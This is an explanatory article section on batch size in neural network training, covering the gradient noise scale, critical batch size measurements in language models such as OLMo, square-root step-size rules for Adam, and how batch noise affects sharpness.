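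Two networks with the same loss can make different predictions. To measure this, Vyas and colleagues added up the absolute differences between two networks' predicted probabilities and halved the sum. If one network assigns 50%, 30% and 20% to three words and another assigns 40%, 40% and 20%, the distance is 0.1. Soon after the switch to large batches, the network's distance from a large-batch network with the same loss fell to about the distance between two large-batch networks with different random seeds. Without the switch, the network stayed farther from the large-batch network.

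This is good evidence that training does not split into separate paths, at least for these small networks. But the test compares only predictions, so it could miss lasting differences in sharpness or in how the networks respond to further training.

### A noise scale measured in examples

If noise only slows training, an engineer needs to know how large a batch can get before further averaging is wasted. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, answered this with a quantity they call the gradient noise scale. It differs from the noise scale g of Smith and Le, which is about ηN/B and describes how much random movement the training settings cause. The gradient noise scale describes the gradients themselves:

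gradient noise scale = (sum of the variances of single-example gradients over all weights) / (squared length of the average gradient)

The gradient noise scale is a number of training examples, and its formula does not include the step size, the batch size or the size of the training set. In the earlier one-weight case, where single-example gradients have mean 2 and variance 5, it is 5/2² = 1.25. If the mean later falls to 0.1 while the variance stays at 5, it rises to 500. The noise scale therefore tends to grow during training.

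To see why it predicts a useful batch size, let G be the average gradient and S the summed variance, and suppose the curvature is h in every direction. One update changes the expected loss by

−η‖G‖² + ½η²h(‖G‖² + S/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of curvature, which noise increases. The change is most negative when

η = (1/h) / (1 + gradient noise scale/B)

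The progress per update, as a share of its maximum, shrinks by the same factor. For example, suppose two weights have average gradients of 0.3 and 0.4 and variances of 10 and 15. The squared length is 0.25 and the summed variance is 25, so the gradient noise scale is 100. If it stays there, and training with exact gradients would take 1,000 updates, the formula gives:

| Batch size | Best step size, as a share of the maximum | Updates | Examples |
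|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| 100 | 50% | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 1,100 | 1,100,000 |

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as the one at which training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. Here it is 100. Compared with a batch of 100, a batch of 10 takes over five times as many updates and saves less than half of the examples, while a batch of 1,000 uses over five times as many examples and saves less than half of the updates.

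Far below the critical batch size, the best step size is nearly proportional to the batch size, so choosing the step size for training speed alone can produce the linear scaling rule. McCandlish and colleagues say that their argument concerns only the training loss, and that the critical batch size would be smaller if noise were useful in itself.

Measured critical batch sizes ranged from 20 to several million across image, text and game-playing tasks. The gradient noise scale usually predicted them to within a factor of about ten. For an LSTM language model, the noise scale averaged 150,000 tokens and the measured critical batch size was 100,000. For an autoencoder, the noise scale was only 2 and the critical batch size was 40.

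The gradient noise scale also rises when the temperature η/B falls. When McCandlish and colleagues lowered the temperature 16-fold for part of a run, the noise scale rose 16-fold, then fell back once they restored the original settings. They attribute the rise to the weights settling closer to the minimum, where the average gradient is small compared with the noise.

### Critical batch size in larger language models

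Later work on language models supports the idea of a critical batch size more than it supports this way of predicting one. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly for OLMo, a family of open language models, at 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They started several branches with different batch sizes from saved points in training, and trained each branch on 2 billion more tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch size before the loss rose by more than 0.01.

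The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, grew quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for both models. The gradient noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend. Merrill and colleagues point out that the theory assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in every direction, while language models usually train with Adam. Zhang, Li and colleagues had found in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019) that Adam had a much larger critical batch size than SGD.

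The branches also changed the step size by the square-root rule instead of searching for the best one, so better tuning might have allowed still larger batches.

Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model on 608 billion tokens with a batch size that doubled twice, and compared this run with runs at two fixed batch sizes. They lowered the step size to zero over a final stage of 50 billion tokens. The last column gives the loss on correct answers to benchmark questions after that stage, in bits per byte. Lower is better in all three loss columns.

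| Batch size in documents | Updates saved | Loss before final stage | Loss after final stage | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| 1,024, rising to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

The small batch had the highest loss before the final stage, but its loss fell the most during that stage. The golden path would explain this, since noise keeps the loss up while the step size is high and matters less as the step size falls. But the small batch also did best on the benchmark answers. The table has only one run per schedule, so this could be chance, but it is a reason not to judge batch sizes by training loss alone.

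The critical batch size also grows with the amount of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule fitted to earlier experiments, in which D is the total number of training tokens:

critical batch size in tokens ≈ 22.91 × D^0.47

This rule gives about 390,000 tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens and 3.4 million for a run of 100 billion, so a hundredfold increase in data raises the result about ninefold. For 608 billion tokens it gives about 8 million, roughly half of what Merrill and colleagues measured late in training. The two figures are slightly different quantities, since the rule gives one value for a whole run and Merrill and colleagues measured at a single point during training.

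In the theory of McCandlish and colleagues, the smallest batch always uses the least data. Two papers from 2026 dispute this. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* studies schedules that hold the step size constant for most of training. It finds that an intermediate batch size reaches a target loss with the least data, and that this batch size rises as the target falls. Near a minimum, noise keeps the average loss about ηv/(4B) above the minimum, so at a constant step size a small batch may never reach a low target. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* proposes a loss formula in which the most data-efficient batch size can also be greater than one.

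Above some batch size, curvature rather than noise should limit the step size. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) compares the step size in use with an estimate of the largest stable one. The step size in use got closer to this estimated limit as the batch grew. Datasets on which it reached the limit at a larger batch size generally also had a larger critical batch size. Raising the peak step size well beyond the limit increased the final loss, so very large steps did not help in these runs.

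### Batches as small as one sequence

Single-pass training usually has a fixed budget of tokens, so smaller batches allow more updates. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* trained a model with 30 million active weights on 600 million tokens, tuning the step size and averaging coefficients of four algorithms at each batch size. All four did best at the smallest batch sizes, and the differences between them grew with batch size.

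Plain SGD was competitive on language models when the batch was small enough, although many researchers had thought it unsuitable for them. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, SGD without momentum at batch size 1 matched AdamW at batch size 512, but the AdamW run used published settings without further tuning. On a smaller model, where the step sizes for both methods were tuned, SGD did slightly worse.

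Earlier experiments had found that very small batches did badly with Adam, probably because of β₂, the coefficient that controls how long Adam averages squared gradients. With β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's weight halves after about 13.5 updates. That is about 6,900 sequences for a batch of 512 but fewer than 14 for a batch of 1. Raising β₂ to the power B′/B when the batch size changes from B to B′ keeps the averaging time constant in tokens. For a change from 512 to 1, this gives 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999. When one of the earlier experiments was repeated with this correction, batches of 16 and 32 did as well as batches of 128 and 256.

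These results don't depend on gradient noise being useful, because averaging many gradients for each update is wasteful while the network is still far from a minimum. The authors suggest that language models remain far from a minimum throughout training. Their results are compatible with those of Vyas and colleagues, because larger batches can be better per update while smaller ones are as good or better per token.

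### Step sizes for Adam

Adam responds differently from SGD to a change in noise because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) derives a stochastic differential equation for Adam and uses it to derive a square-root rule for the step size.

In their simplest case, the noise is much larger than the average gradient. A batch four times as large then needs twice the step size η to move the weights equally far in one pass, as in the simplified algorithm of Dang and colleagues. Doubling η also keeps the total variance the same, because each update adds about η² of variance and there are a quarter as many updates.

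For Adam, the quantity to hold constant is therefore η²/B rather than η/B. The derivation holds only if noise dominates the gradient. Malladi and colleagues showed that no SDE approximation can exist when the gradient dominates the noise, so the rule should fail for very large batches.

*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) objects to deriving such rules from the SDE alone, because a change of settings can leave the equation the same but alter the starting values of its variables, so that training follows a different course. The paper proposes choosing rules that preserve a result of interest, such as the final loss.

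Measurements only partly support the square-root rule, which corresponds to a power of 0.5:

- McCandlish and colleagues found that the best step size for Adam and RMSprop grew as the batch size to a power between 0.5 and 1, depending on the task, and then levelled off.
- *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found a power of 0.56 for batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The lowest loss at each batch size varied by no more than 0.004.
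- In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, the best step size for Adam only tripled between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, whereas the rule predicts a 32-fold increase. This corresponds to a power of about 0.16.

The last result may be less precise than it looks, because nearly every step size worked well with a batch of 1. Still, the power clearly varies with the range of batch sizes and the training method. The speed-only view also predicts the near-constant loss in the hypersphere experiment. The best step size differed between batch sizes, but when each batch size used its best step size, an eightfold difference in batch size barely changed the loss.

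### Batch noise and sharpness in Adam

Even if noise doesn't improve the loss in a single pass, it may affect sharpness. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, extended the method behind the penalties of Barrett and Dherin to Adam with random batches. In their theory, Adam acts as if someone had added a penalty on the sum of the absolute slopes, which they use as an approximate measure of sharpness. For the full batch, the strength of the penalty is proportional to

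β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

where β₁ controls the average of the gradients and β₂ the average of their squares. With the common values of 0.9 and 0.999, this is 9 − 999 = −990. A negative penalty rewards steepness, so full-batch Adam should drift towards sharper regions. If the coefficients are equal, the effect disappears.

Batch noise adds a term proportional to the gradient noise scale divided by the batch size. With β₁ = 0.9, this term reverses the effect of β₂ when the batch size falls below about twice the gradient noise scale. Well above that size, a larger β₂ should lead to sharper regions, and well below it to flatter ones. Cattaneo and Shigida therefore recommend equal coefficients for large batches and the usual 0.9 and 0.999 for small ones. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* also recommends a high β₂ for small batches, but its reason is the averaging time.

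In a small Transformer trained on a short text until it overfitted, a larger β₂ mostly improved the best validation result when batches were small. This effect gradually reversed as the batch size grew. Sharpness showed a similar reversal in a model with 280 million weights trained on about 25 billion tokens without repeats.

Sharpness might matter after single-pass training for reasons other than overfitting. Cattaneo and Shigida cite evidence that sharper models forget more during later training and lose more performance when their weights are stored with fewer digits. But the theory keeps only the leading effects of noise, so it predicts the direction of an effect and not its exact size. The batch size at which the reversal happens is also uncertain, though the OLMo measurements suggest it could be far below the critical batch size if it is close to the gradient noise scale.

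### When the text repeats

How step size and gradient noise affect test accuracy becomes relevant again when developers run short of new text. Cattaneo and Shigida note that limited supplies of high-quality data make several passes increasingly useful. They also note that parts of post-training, which follows the main training run, already use several passes and are prone to overfitting.

In the offline experiments of Vyas and colleagues, GPT-2-small behaved much like the image networks, with small batches reaching a lower test loss. The loss curves for repeated and new data were nearly the same at first, so small batches helped only after the network had gone through the data several times. As in the equal-update tests on images, larger batches repeated the data more often. A batch of 512 sequences gets through 100 million tokens in about 95 updates, compared with about 763 for a batch of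 64. Vyas and colleagues compared the best loss each run reached, which limits the effect of overfitting late in training but doesn't remove the difference in repetition.

They also used the same step size for every batch size and no weight decay. Stronger regularisation might have closed the gap, as label smoothing did for large batches on ImageNet. Vyas and colleagues advise using a small batch when data is scarce, even if it leaves some of the hardware idle. If regularisation can replace the noise, engineers could keep the large batch and train faster. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) examines this choice for language models, weighing batch size and regularisation together with the GPU time they require.
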